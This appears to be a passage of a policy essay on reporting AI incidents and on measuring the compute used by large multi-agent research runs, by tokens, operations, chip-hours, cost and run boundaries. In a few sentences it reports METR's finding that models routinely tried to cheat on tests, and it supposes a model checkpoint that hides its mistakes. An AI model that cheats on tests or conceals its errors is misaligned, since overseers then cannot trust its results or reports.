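Companies already face several sets of rules. The law firm Wiley complains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, alongside California's 15-day one, creates another state standard while the Trump administration wants a single federal one. The present reports must take little work, since both states ask for the same four items and few events qualify, but wider duties would take more. Arnold and Llerena mention METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a company with thousands of agents had to report every such attempt separately, its staff would spend their time filling in forms, and officials could not read them all.

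To deal with this, Arnold and Llerena would have companies report most incidents periodically. In urgent cases, companies would send only a simple notice at first, then the details once they have the problem under control. That seems right for research runs, where a quarterly table of attempts, grouped by type and shown alongside the amount of agent work, would be more useful than thousands of forms.

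A good incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or methods that rivals would like to copy, so confidentiality is a real concern. The states have already done much to address it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to obtain whatever OpenAI may have filed about Hugging Face. Officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena worry more about too little sharing. They point out that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, which could leave important information with a state agency that has neither the expertise nor the authority to act on it.

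The most difficult objection is that reporting rules could discourage thorough testing. OpenAI switched off its usual safety filters in the July test to find out how good the models were at hacking. Regulators should want companies to run tests like that in a secure environment. But if reporting an alarming result can lead to a lawsuit, a company has a reason to test less aggressively or avoid looking closely at its logs. Arnold and Llerena find a similar problem in rules that require a report only when a company has carried out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment. They recommend setting such requirements and letting companies submit anonymized, aggregated reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems.

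California's suit will probably make this worse in the short run. The state says the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI itself. That figure is now one of the main allegations against the company, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed. Under the new Illinois law, developers must send incident reports to the attorney general, who can also sue them for penalties. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to that state's attorney general. A legislature could reduce the risk by barring penalties based on a prompt and honest report while keeping them for companies that report late or not at all. Neither California's law nor New York's offers that protection.

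## Which unit to count in

To calculate an incident rate, a regulator has to divide the number of incidents by some measure of how much the agents worked, and the choice of measure can change which of two runs looks larger. Times Higher Education reported on an experiment, published on alphaXiv, in which 936 agents did research for 12 weeks and exchanged 9,500 messages. OpenAI's agents sent about 284 times as many messages on Navier–Stokes. But if the 936 agents ran day and night for 12 weeks, they worked 1.9 million agent-hours, more than twice the most that OpenAI's 10,000 agents could have worked in 88 hours. Neither the message counts nor the agent-hours show how much compute each run used.

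The table compares eight candidate units.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can read it off | What distorts it | How a company could shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Text the models write, including reasoning | Developer; customers, from their bills | Model size; everything the models read | Use a larger model that writes less |
| All tokens | Text written and read, with repeats | Developer; customers, from their bills | Agents rereading their own history | Leave out cached tokens without saying so |
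| Operations | Arithmetic on the chips | Developer | Rough formulas | Use a formula that omits part of the work |
| Chip-hours | Time that chips are busy or reserved | Developer or cloud provider | Chip generation; idle time | Assign shared chips to another project |
| Energy | Electricity | Data center operator | Cooling; other jobs in the building | Count only the chips |
| Money at list price | What a customer would pay | Anyone with full token counts and a price list | Price changes; models with no price | Choose a cheap reference model |
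| Agent-hours | Time that agents are running | Developer | Speed; waiting; agents with trivial jobs | Run fewer, faster agents |
| Messages | Communication between agents | Developer | Length; number of readers | Have agents share files instead |

### Tokens written and tokens read

Output tokens are the easiest unit to count, because providers already track them for billing. But a count of output tokens doesn't reflect the model's size, and it excludes everything the agents read, which is most of what they process.

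A run's total token count can be far larger than its output token count. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (November 2026), Gao and Xiao had Claude agents rebuild the data behind 324 papers, reproduce each paper's main estimate, and re-estimate it under other defensible choices of method. In ten sampled runs, each covering one paper, the median was 1.29 million output tokens and 126 million total tokens, including cached ones, so the total was about 98 times the output.

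An agent can easily read about 100 times as many tokens as it writes, because it normally rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, for a total of 200,000, and reads only its own earlier text. It reads 1,000 tokens at the second step, 2,000 at the third, and so on up to 199,000 at the last. That adds up to 19.9 million tokens read, about 100 times the number written.

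The total therefore depends heavily on how engineers manage the agents' memory. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that stores research results for agents to reuse in later tasks, and compares it with agents that carry their full history forward. Over five research topics, the agents with full history used 92.6 million tokens on the initial tasks and 297.2 million on the follow-up tasks. The agents with stored results used 22.8 million and 20.4 million. A regulator who ranked projects by total tokens would rank the agents with full history far higher on the follow-up tasks, mostly because they repeatedly reread that history.

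The paper also uses a better measure, "new tokens", which counts output tokens plus the input tokens that were not in the cache. The model has to process all of these in full. New tokens include cache writes (input that the system processes once and stores for later) but not cache reads (stored input that it reuses).

### From tokens to operations

A common approximation for inference is:

operations per token ≈ 2 × N

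N is the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N can be much smaller than the total. For each active parameter, the model does about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the factor of 2. The rule applies to both input and output tokens, provided the model processes them in full.

The main thing the rule leaves out is attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones in its context, meaning the text it currently has in view. In a standard design, attention adds roughly this many operations for each new token:

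4 × layers × width × context length

Layers are the successive stages of processing, and width is how many numbers represent a token within each stage. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 would have about 1.2 × 10^11 parameters, so the rule gives 2.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Attention adds another 2.4 × 10^11 when the context reaches 60,000 tokens, and ten times that at 600,000. Some newer designs reduce the operations needed for attention by letting each token attend to only part of the context.

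Caching has the opposite effect, because the model does not repeat the 2 × N operations for a cached token. But new tokens still attend to the cached ones, so cached tokens still add some computation. Applying the rule to all tokens overstates the compute when most are cached, and applying it only to new tokens understates the compute when contexts are long.

### The Navier–Stokes run in operations

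OpenAI published the output tokens for this run but not the model's size, so any conversion needs assumptions. The estimates below assume that:

- N is between 10^11 and 10^12, a guess at the size of a frontier model
- every version of the model used during the run had the same N
- attention adds nothing
- the 130 billion output tokens cover the whole run

Under these assumptions, generating the output took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No law applies that threshold to a run, but it is useful for judging the run's size.

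Including input tokens requires the further assumption that OpenAI's agents read as many tokens for each token they wrote as the agents in the finance study did. The run would then have processed about 1.3 × 10^13 tokens. If nothing was cached, that would have taken between 2.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if N was above about 4 × 10^11. Whether the run crossed that threshold could therefore depend on the input and cache figures, which OpenAI did not report.

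The assumption that nothing was cached is almost certainly wrong. Gao and Xiao's total includes cached tokens, though they do not say how many. Other recent papers report cached tokens separately. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes an agent's analysis of brain-imaging data that used 0.89 million output tokens, 19.9 million cache writes and 180.2 million cache reads, with hardly any other input. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists the AI work behind the paper, including two tasks in which cache reads made up 97 to 98% of all tokens. The share was about half for the agent system in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), which researches and writes short reports.

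The table applies each of these ratios to OpenAI's 130 billion output tokens. The operation counts include only new tokens. The last column uses GPT-6 Astra's list prices, with cache writes priced as ordinary input.

| Source of the ratio | All tokens per output token | New tokens per output token | FLOP if N is 10^11 to 10^12 | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 1 | 1 | 2.6 × 10^22 to 2.6 × 10^23 | $6.5 million |
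| Finance study, if nothing was cached | 98 | 98 | 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 | $132 million |
| Brain-imaging analysis | 226 | 23 | 6.1 × 10^23 to 6.1 × 10^24 | $62 million |
| *PCF All The Way Down*, drafting and corrections | 346 | 5.3 | 1.4 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 | $56 million |
| *PCF All The Way Down*, an analysis and its review | 192 | 5.2 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 | $36 million |
| Short research reports | 68 | 32 | 8.4 × 10^23 to 8.4 × 10^24 | $52 million |

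All four rows with a known cache split stay below 10^25, even with a trillion active parameters. The highest is close enough that attention over long contexts could push it above that threshold.

These four examples also come from much smaller jobs, and a group of 10,000 agents may cache less well. A system can usually reuse its stored processing of a text only if everything before that text is identical. Agents with different histories therefore each have to process an incoming message in full. If messages averaged 500 tokens, the 2.7 million messages contained 1.35 billion tokens. With N at 10^12, reading them would take more than 10^25 FLOP if about 3,700 agents read each message. Each of the 10,000 agents would then have read about 500 million tokens of messages, nearly 40 times what it wrote. That would be a strange way to organize research, so the run probably stayed below 10^25 FLOP.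 OpenAI could settle whether it did by publishing the number of new tokens and the rough size of its model.

### Chip-hours and energy

A developer or cloud provider can read chip-hours from its scheduling records without knowing anything about the model. Chip-hours also include the compute used for attention, which the token formula leaves out. But a new chip can do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one, and chips often run far below their peak speed during inference because they wait for data from memory. One chip also serves many agents at once, so a run with 10,000 agents does not need 10,000 chips.

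Converting chip-hours into operations requires knowing what share of their peak speed the chips reached. For example, 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 146,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half of peak, but nearly 1.5 million at a twentieth of peak.

According to Axios, OpenAI's executives mentioned a cost of "millions of dollars", which allows a rough check on the estimates above. If $5 million went entirely to renting H100s, at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for 2024, it would buy 1.7 to 3.3 million chip-hours, or 19,000 to 38,000 chips for 88 hours. At half of peak speed, those chips could perform 3 to 6 × 10^24 operations. This again suggests a total below 10^25, but newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and the executives may have meant some other kind of cost.

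Anthropic has disclosed chip-hours for one project, though not for the model's own inference. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude could use up to 12,500 H100 hours in a 48-hour session to design small proteins that bind to a target. That equals about 260 chips running for the full 48 hours. The hours went to the design and folding programs that Claude launched, so a token count would not include them. Claude may have used fewer hours than this limit.

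Energy has the same strengths and weaknesses. A meter reading is hard to dispute, but it usually covers a whole building, where training, customers' requests and research agents all run. Somebody has to divide the electricity among them, and a company could shift the total by choosing how to divide it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 1.7 to 3.3 million chip-hours in the example would use at most 1.2 to 2.3 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Energy is useful for judging the strain on a power grid, but two runs that do the same amount of arithmetic can use very different amounts of electricity if one has newer chips.

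### Money at list price

List prices combine different kinds of tokens into one number. According to *PCF All The Way Down*, GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million ordinary input tokens and $1 per million cache reads. At long contexts, the output price rises to $75 and the two input prices double. OpenAI's 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million at the standard rate and $9.75 million at the long-context rate.

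Output tokens are usually a small part of the bill. In the brain-imaging example, they accounted for about $13 of the $140 cost, at the prices of an older Claude model. Most of the rest went on cache writes and reads. With the four known splits, the whole Navier–Stokes run would cost between $36 million and $62 million at Astra's normal rates. Latent Space's guess of more than $40 million falls within that range. That guess is also compatible with OpenAI's "millions of dollars" if the company's own costs are well below what it charges customers.

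The main weakness of money as a unit is that companies can change their prices without changing the work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a cut in the price of cache reads that would lower a typical bill by an estimated 25%, and the bill for highly agentic work by up to about 45%. A run could look little more than half as big after this cut even if the chips did the same arithmetic. An unreleased model has no list price, so the company or an outsider must choose a stand-in. *PCF All The Way Down* gives the price of GPT-6 Sol as $10 per million output tokens, and at that price OpenAI's output would cost $1.3 million instead of $6.5 million.

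A regulator could avoid some of this by fixing one set of prices and applying it to every company for several years. The result would be a weighted count of tokens rather than a price anyone pays, and the weights would only loosely match the computation.

Money is still a convenient unit for small projects. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that agents assessed ten published management studies for $553 at list prices, with a median of $56 per study. A reader can compare a dollar figure with the cost of a human assistant more easily than a figure like 10^22 operations.

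### Agent-hours and messages

If all 10,000 agents in the successful group ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours. Each would have written about 41 output tokens a second, or roughly 30 English words, without a break. But many of the agents probably joined later, after OpenAI moved them from other problems. If all of them worked only during the last 38 hours, the total falls to 380,000 agent-hours and the speed rises to 95 tokens a second. Both speeds assume that these agents wrote all 130 billion tokens.

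Studies measure agents' time in different ways. Gao and Xiao report a median of 22.4 hours from the first agent to the last, including waits, but 7.05 hours of work when they add up the time of the agents with research or checking roles. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports a median of 3.2 hours of active agent time, which is longer than the median elapsed time of 2.6 hours. One of its studies took 12.8 hours because a review had to wait for a long calculation. An agent that waits twelve hours for a program to finish could therefore add twelve hours to the total or almost none, depending on whether waits are counted.

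The number of agents is no more reliable. The median paper in the finance study used 87.5 agents, but most were executors, which ran check scripts and other commands and made no decisions. The median number of agents with an actual role was 20. A company could change a run's apparent size by a factor of about four by choosing whether to count executors.

Message counts measure communication and can be almost unrelated to compute, as the 48,000 output tokens per message on Navier–Stokes suggest. The word "message" also has several meanings. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records an agent that worked alone for 3 hours and 34 minutes and produced 54 "model messages", which were steps in its own work. Its count by OpenAI's definition would be close to zero, because it sent nothing to other agents until it returned its report.

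### What other runs disclosed

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The attempt failed but produced a new result on a related problem. The paper reports 31 million output tokens over two sessions and about 60 agents that worked under a coordinating agent for a day and a half.

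The 31 million tokens and the 60 agents seem to cover different work, so the average they give, about 520,000 tokens per agent, may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, the 60 agents belong to the later session, and two of them never ran. An earlier session had used about 1,000 short-lived agents. If the 31 million tokens include that session, the average is closer to 29,000. The count of 60 also leaves out four agents that other agents launched and seven from a follow-up project.

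Anthropic gave similar figures for a project in which dozens of agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents generated about six billion output tokens in 11 days, nearly 200 times the output of the Riemann attempt but less than a twentieth of the output on Navier–Stokes.

The token count for a biology project is harder to interpret. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that agents had found the system while searching DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a survey across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports about 950 agents, 21 hours and 210 million tokens, but doesn't separate input from output. If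 the 210 million are all output tokens, the agents wrote almost seven times as much as those in the Riemann attempt. If the total includes input, and the finance study's ratio of 98 input tokens to 1 output token applies, they wrote only about 2.1 million, less than a tenth as much as in the Riemann attempt.

The last two rows of the table follow press accounts, and the studies themselves may give more.

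| Run | Agents | Elapsed time | Output tokens | All tokens | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 in the successful group | 88 hours | about 130 billion | – | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis | about 60 in the later session | a day and a half for the later session | 31 million over both sessions | – | – |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | about 6 billion | – | – |
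| Finance study, median per paper | 87.5 | 22.4 hours | 1.29 million | 126 million | – |
| Anthropic, enzyme search | about 950 | 21 hours | 210 million tokens of an unspecified kind | see left | – |
| alphaXiv experiment | 936 | 12 weeks | – | – | 9,500 |

Every row has a number of agents and a duration, but neither measures compute, and multiplying them works only if all the agents ran the whole time. Four of the six runs have output token counts, but only one has a clear total. No row gives operations, chip-hours, energy or an exact cost. Even the finance study, which has the most complete token figures, does not give the number of cached tokens.

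### The smallest set that would allow comparison

No single unit is enough. Operations come closest, because they mean roughly the same thing for a large model and a small one, but outsiders cannot check a bare total. Tokens are easier to check against logs and bills, but they cannot be compared across models of different sizes. A useful report would therefore include:

- output tokens, new input tokens (including cache writes) and cache reads, listed separately for each model
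- total operations for inference, including attention, with the method of calculation
- chip-hours for the programs that agents launch, with the type of chip

The list price does not need its own line, because a reader could calculate it from the token counts. Energy is useful for other purposes but adds little to a comparison of computing work. Counts of agents, agent-hours and messages help explain how the agents were organized, but a company could leave them out without making its compute harder to compare.

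The objection to this list is that it would reveal the model's size. Anyone could divide the operations by the new tokens, halve the result and get a rough value for N, which most developers keep secret. A company could give the exact number of operations to a regulator and publish only the nearest power of ten, which would leave the model's size uncertain by about a factor of ten.

Companies would also have to record the figures during a run. *PCF All The Way Down* gives no cost for some earlier sessions because nobody had recorded their usage. The costs in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* are averages over successful attempts. That is reasonable for estimating the price of a finished report, but it would understate the cost of a research run in which most attempts fail. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would have to add new input tokens and cache reads, separate the tokens by model, give an order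 of magnitude for the operations, and count the chip-hours that its agents' programs used.

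## What belongs to a run when the model changes midway

Even complete token and operation counts are of little use unless the reader knows which work they cover. For example, OpenAI counted 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes but 300 billion for everything it attempted. Start dates cause similar confusion. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI deployed the agents on August 28 and had its answer within 88 hours. But OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and launched the agents on September 1. Counted from August 28, the work took about eight days and included a good deal of training.

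Carbon accounting shows how much a figure can depend on what it includes. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, estimated that a million tokens from a mid-range model cause 0.039 kg of emissions, including a share of the final training runs. Including a share of all model development instead makes the figure 1.5 to 2.9 times as large, although the chips that served the customer did the same work.

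The right boundary also depends on the question being asked. The European Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To find out whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must also count the compute used for other work that improved the model, such as generating private synthetic data.

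### Which attempts count

The compute total for the Navier–Stokes proof should include the groups that failed. Nobody knew at launch which version of the problem would yield a solution, so the groups working on versions A and B were part of the search. The Commission similarly includes discarded samples when it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The Euler result is a harder case because it came from a different problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, which is at most 5,000 agent-hours. If they wrote at the 41 to 95 tokens a second estimated earlier for the Navier–Stokes agents, they produced between 0.7 and 1.7 billion output tokens. That is about 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, even though the result persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and was included in the agents' prompts.

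A rule that ignored small contributions might therefore leave out the Euler work. Llopis-Garcia uses such a rule for emissions, generally excluding sources below 1% of the footprint. That makes sense for carbon because a small source has a small effect, but in research a small amount of compute can produce the idea that everything else depends on.

A better test is whether one group's findings went into another group's prompts, as suggested earlier for split runs. The Euler result meets this test, but the work on the other Millennium problems does not unless OpenAI also put findings from it into the Navier–Stokes prompts. Agents that moved over from those problems would count from when they moved, so OpenAI would need a record of each move.

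A company should also publish the total for the whole effort. Otherwise it can decide what to count as part of the run after seeing which attempt succeeded. Suppose it uses 10 billion tokens on each of 20 problems and solves one. The solution took 10 billion tokens, but a rival hoping for a similar success would need closer to 200 billion, because it would not know in advance which problem to choose. OpenAI published both totals in tokens but not in dollars. The "millions of dollars" that Axios reported may leave out the cost of the other 170 billion tokens.

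Businesses have the same difficulty with everyday work. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) describes a sales order that passes through a pricing agent, an agent that enters the order and another that handles problems such as a credit hold. Each may use a different model on a different cloud. The cloud bills don't show which order the tokens were for, and the activity logs don't show prices. A laboratory could avoid this by labeling every model call with its run and problem. The labels could go into the token records that, according to Ansari, large providers already keep for every request.

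### Which models count

OpenAI used at least two versions of its internal model, as well as Codex and GPT-6 Astra. Codex belongs in the total because the successful group received prompts that drew on its summaries. GPT-6 Astra joined only after the agents had found the proof, so whether it counts depends on whether the run ended with the proof, at 88 hours, or with the version checked by computer in Lean, at 105 hours. OpenAI announced the two together, so the last 17 hours should count, with Astra's tokens listed separately.

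The Commission's guidelines treat the two versions of the internal model as one because the same company developed both. For changes by another company, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the one-third test for training compute serves as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These rules determine who has legal duties, but they are too coarse for the record of a run, since OpenAI found a further trained version worth switching to within about eight days.

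Researchers can instead split a run into segments, starting a new one whenever the model version, the tools or the safeguards change. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Segment | Model version | Hours | Output tokens | New input tokens | Tools | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint A | 0 to 40 | 20 billion | 80 billion | Code | Monitoring, no internet |
| 2 | Checkpoint A | 40 to 60 | 15 billion | 60 billion | Code, stored web pages | Monitoring, no internet |
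| 3 | Summarizing model | 58 to 60 | 1 billion | 10 billion | None | Staff review |
| 4 | Checkpoint B | 60 to 100 | 60 billion | 240 billion | Code, stored web pages | Stricter monitoring, no internet |
| 5 | Released model | 100 to 115 | 4 billion | 10 billion | Proof checker | Monitoring, no internet |

The totals are 100 billion output tokens and 400 billion new input tokens. Checkpoint A wrote 35% of the output and checkpoint B wrote 60%. If the company later discovered that checkpoint B tends to hide its mistakes, it would know which 60 billion tokens to search. Similarly, if the number of chips changes during training, a provider using the Commission's hardware formula for training compute calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

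A name such as "checkpoint B" is a weak identifier because staff can reuse it. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is safer because in practice it changes if anyone alters a single weight. Few researchers identify even their test software this precisely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi of well-known agent benchmark papers. None of the papers fully specified its test environment by hash, and they disclosed essentially nothing about inference costs.

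Thousands of agents would probably not all switch at the same moment. Both versions might work side by side for an hour or two, so a company should divide the tokens by version rather than by time. The new version would also have to reprocess earlier text, because the stored results were computed with the old weights. If 10,000 agents each had a history of 200,000 tokens, the new version would have to process 2 billion tokens. This is a small amount of compute for a run like OpenAI's, but it belongs in the new version's segment.

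The last column would be easy to fill in for the Navier–Stokes run, because OpenAI reported that it kept the same safeguards throughout. But OpenAI did not report when it switched models, which versions it used, or whether it had tested the later version for dangerous behavior before giving it to the agents.

### Training that continues during the run

Training can take so much compute that including it in a run's total obscures how much the run itself used. Suppose every model in the invented example uses 5 × 10^11 parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, the run's 500 billion new tokens take about 5 × 10^23 operations. If training the model took 10^26 operations, including them would make the total about 200 times as large. If ten runs each included them, their totals would add up to more than 10^27 operations, although the company had trained the model only once.

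One way to avoid this is to give each run a share. Llopis-Garcia divides the emissions from a model's final training runs by the number of tokens the model processes over its lifetime:

training share per token = emissions from training ÷ (365 × tokens per day × years in service)

The same method works for operations, but it makes the run's total depend on what the company decides months later. If the model in the example processes a trillion tokens a day for a year, each token's share of the training compute is about 2.7 × 10^11 operations. The run's share is then 1.4 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of its inference compute. If the company instead abandons the model after only 10 trillion tokens, the run's share rises to 5 × 10^24, ten times its inference compute.

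The GHG Protocol, a widely used set of standards for counting companies' greenhouse gas emissions, takes the opposite approach to machinery and buildings. A company that buys a machine counts all the emissions from making it in the year of purchase instead of spreading them over the machine's life. Llopis-Garcia argues that this rule covers a buyer's own equipment, not how a supplier divides its emissions among customers. Established practice therefore supports both approaches.

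For research runs, it seems simplest to keep a separate account of each model's training. The run's record would state only how much training each checkpoint had received. If checkpoint A had received 1.00 × 10^26 operations and checkpoint B 1.05 × 10^26, a reader could see that B had received 5 × 10^24 more, but that amount would not count toward the run. Llopis-Garcia similarly reports the wider cost of developing models on its own line and never in the main figure.

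Sometimes the same operations belong to both accounts. A company could use reinforcement learning to update a model from the agents' attempts while they were still working on the problem. The operations used for those attempts would then help both to produce the result and to train the model. The company could list them in both accounts but should count them only once in any overall total. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that it trained on its agents' attempts in this way.

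### How the purpose changes the total

OpenAI wrote that it launched the effort to "evaluate" its new model. The word matters because rules differ on which kinds of work they include. The table shows how the 5 × 10^23 operations in the invented run could be treated under the seven categories of Chan and colleagues and under the Commission's guidelines.

| Purpose | Likely category in a report on compute shares | Amount added to a model's training compute in the EU |
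|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Evaluation | None, if it is purely diagnostic |
| Research | Experimentation or internal inference | None, if it improves models only through what people learn |
| Work for a customer | External deployment | None |
| Making private training data | Probably post-training | All of it, including discarded attempts |

"Evaluation" fits the start of OpenAI's effort, when the company had a new model and wanted to see which hard problems it could solve, but it fits the later stages less well. Someone measuring a model's ability would normally keep the conditions fixed, but OpenAI moved agents to the most promising problem, replaced the model and passed ideas between groups. By then its main aim was evidently to solve the problem. A fair record could label the first stage as evaluation and the rest as research, and state when the first stage ended.

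A run's purpose can also change after it ends, if OpenAI later trains a model on the agents' private transcripts. The company would then need to add a note to the old record, so it should keep the record for as long as it might reuse the transcripts.

Publishing the text could have the opposite effect, because the Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access. OpenAI has published the proof and its Lean version, so it could arguably train a model on both without counting the compute that produced them. The exemption makes sense for a company that finds such text online, but it is lenient toward the company that produced it.

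### Seven principles for counting compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, February 2025) is the most systematic attempt to settle such questions. It starts from laws that place duties on developers when a model's cost or compute passes a threshold. If a law does not specify exactly what to count, a developer can stay below the threshold by counting less.

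Casper and colleagues' main example is distillation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of the more powerful R1, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to prevent such omissions. They wrote the principles for the development of AI systems, so some fit a research run better than others.

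| Principle | How it applies to a run with many agents |
|---|---|
| Count all cost and compute upstream of the final system | Covers failed groups and borrowed results, but only if the proof takes the place of the "final system" |
| Exclude open resources that already existed | Leaves out the published mathematics that the agents read |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Leaves out monitoring of the agents, but not the proof in Lean |
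| Allow reasonable estimates | Useful for operations, rarely necessary for tokens |
| Require itemized reports | Fits well, with each segment as an item |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Helps with a customer's run, because the customer knows the bill but not the operations |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Fits, although a whole run can take place between two updates |

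The fifth principle is the most useful here. It would have a developer describe the purpose of each activity, justify any estimate or exemption, show the calculation, and give the final cost and compute. If a company also added the model version and dates, the result would be close to the table of segments.

The first principle is the hardest to apply to research runs because Casper and colleagues are referring to an AI system, such as a chatbot, while OpenAI's run produced a proof. Read strictly, the principle might not cover a research run on a finished model. But the Navier–Stokes model was still in training, and Casper and colleagues define development to include testing. OpenAI's description of the run as an evaluation would therefore be a reason to count it toward the model's total, although under the Commission's guidelines the same description is a reason to leave the run out.

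The two also differ on distillation. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines supported counting the "teacher" model's training compute. The final guidelines, from July 2025, let providers leave it out.

Casper and colleagues also want to make it harder for developers to lower their compute count by publishing their own work. They suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind an open resource if the developer released it shortly before starting the new model, for example within six months. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have to count the compute behind the Navier–Stokes proof if it started a new model using the proof this winter.

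They leave open how to treat several very similar models, which matters a great deal for a run like OpenAI's. They suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or whole families of models instead, but they make no detailed proposal. Two checkpoints of one model, a few days apart, are an extreme case of this problem.

### What greenhouse gas accounting offers

Companies that count their emissions have faced the same boundary questions since the GHG Protocol published its first corporate standard in 2001. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* describes three scopes of emissions. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, including those from making the goods it buys and from customers using what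 it sells.

The scopes do not overlap within one company, but they do overlap between companies. In an example from the protocol's Scope 3 standard, a coal company emits 5 tons, a power station that burns its coal emits 100, and a utility delivers the electricity to a consumer. Each of the four reports 105 tons across all its scopes, for a total of 420 tons, four times the actual emissions. The protocol allows this because each company can do something different to reduce the same emissions, but it warns against adding up scope 3 figures across companies.

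A similar division would suit research runs. A run's direct compute would be everything it used itself, and its upstream compute would be the compute used by the earlier work it drew on. The same compute could be direct for one run and upstream for another, so only the direct figures could be added together without double counting. The table applies this division to OpenAI's work.

| Part of the work | Place in the Navier–Stokes record | What OpenAI has published |
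|---|---|---|
| Agents on all four versions of Navier–Stokes | Direct | About 130 billion output tokens, possibly without versions A and B |
| Codex and GPT-6 Astra | Direct, listed by model | 17 hours for GPT-6 Astra |
| Programs that the agents launched | Direct, in chip-hours | Nothing |
| Euler group | Upstream here, direct in its own record | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours |
| Training of the internal model | Upstream here, direct in the model's account | The start date |
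| Other problems | Only in the total for the whole effort | At most about 170 billion output tokens, by subtraction |

If a law required companies to declare runs above a certain size, the Euler group's compute should count toward that size, so that companies could not avoid declaring a run by splitting the work. A company would calculate its total compute for the year by adding up only the direct figures.

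The protocol also has rules for shared ownership. Suppose two companies own a computing cluster 60 to 40 and the first operates it. They can divide the emissions by ownership, 60% and 40%, or assign all of them to the operator. Either method adds up to 100%, but if the first company uses the operator method and the second uses the ownership method, together they report 140%. Partners in a joint research run on shared chips would also need to use the same method.

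Two other rules would transfer easily. A company may leave out part of its scope 3 emissions only if it discloses and justifies the omission. If it changes its boundary, it must explain the change and may have to recalculate earlier years. OpenAI could meet the first rule with a sentence or two about the groups on versions A and B.

The analogy has limits. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues that the protocol's scope 3 boundary does not produce comparable totals, even for companies in the same industry, and calls for a narrower one. GHG Protocol is also still changing its rules, and is merging its corporate standards into one that it is developing with ISO, the international standards body (*Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan*, 2026). Upstream compute would probably cause similar arguments, since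 almost any AI result draws on years of earlier models and experiments. A regulator that wants to compare runs should therefore start with direct compute and ask companies only to name the checkpoints and earlier results they used.

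## Whether more compute means more research

A regulator that knew how much compute a run used would still want to know what that compute can achieve. People who want companies to declare large runs assume that more compute makes the same model more capable, while defenders of training thresholds think the choice of model matters far more. Both sides can cite experiments, but almost all of them involve much smaller jobs than the Navier–Stokes run.

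### Scores at larger token budgets

The broadest test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for 12 models from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. In the main experiment, six of the models made ten attempts at each task on five benchmarks. In half of the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. They could submit new answers repeatedly, and when their context filled up, a summary replaced the older parts.

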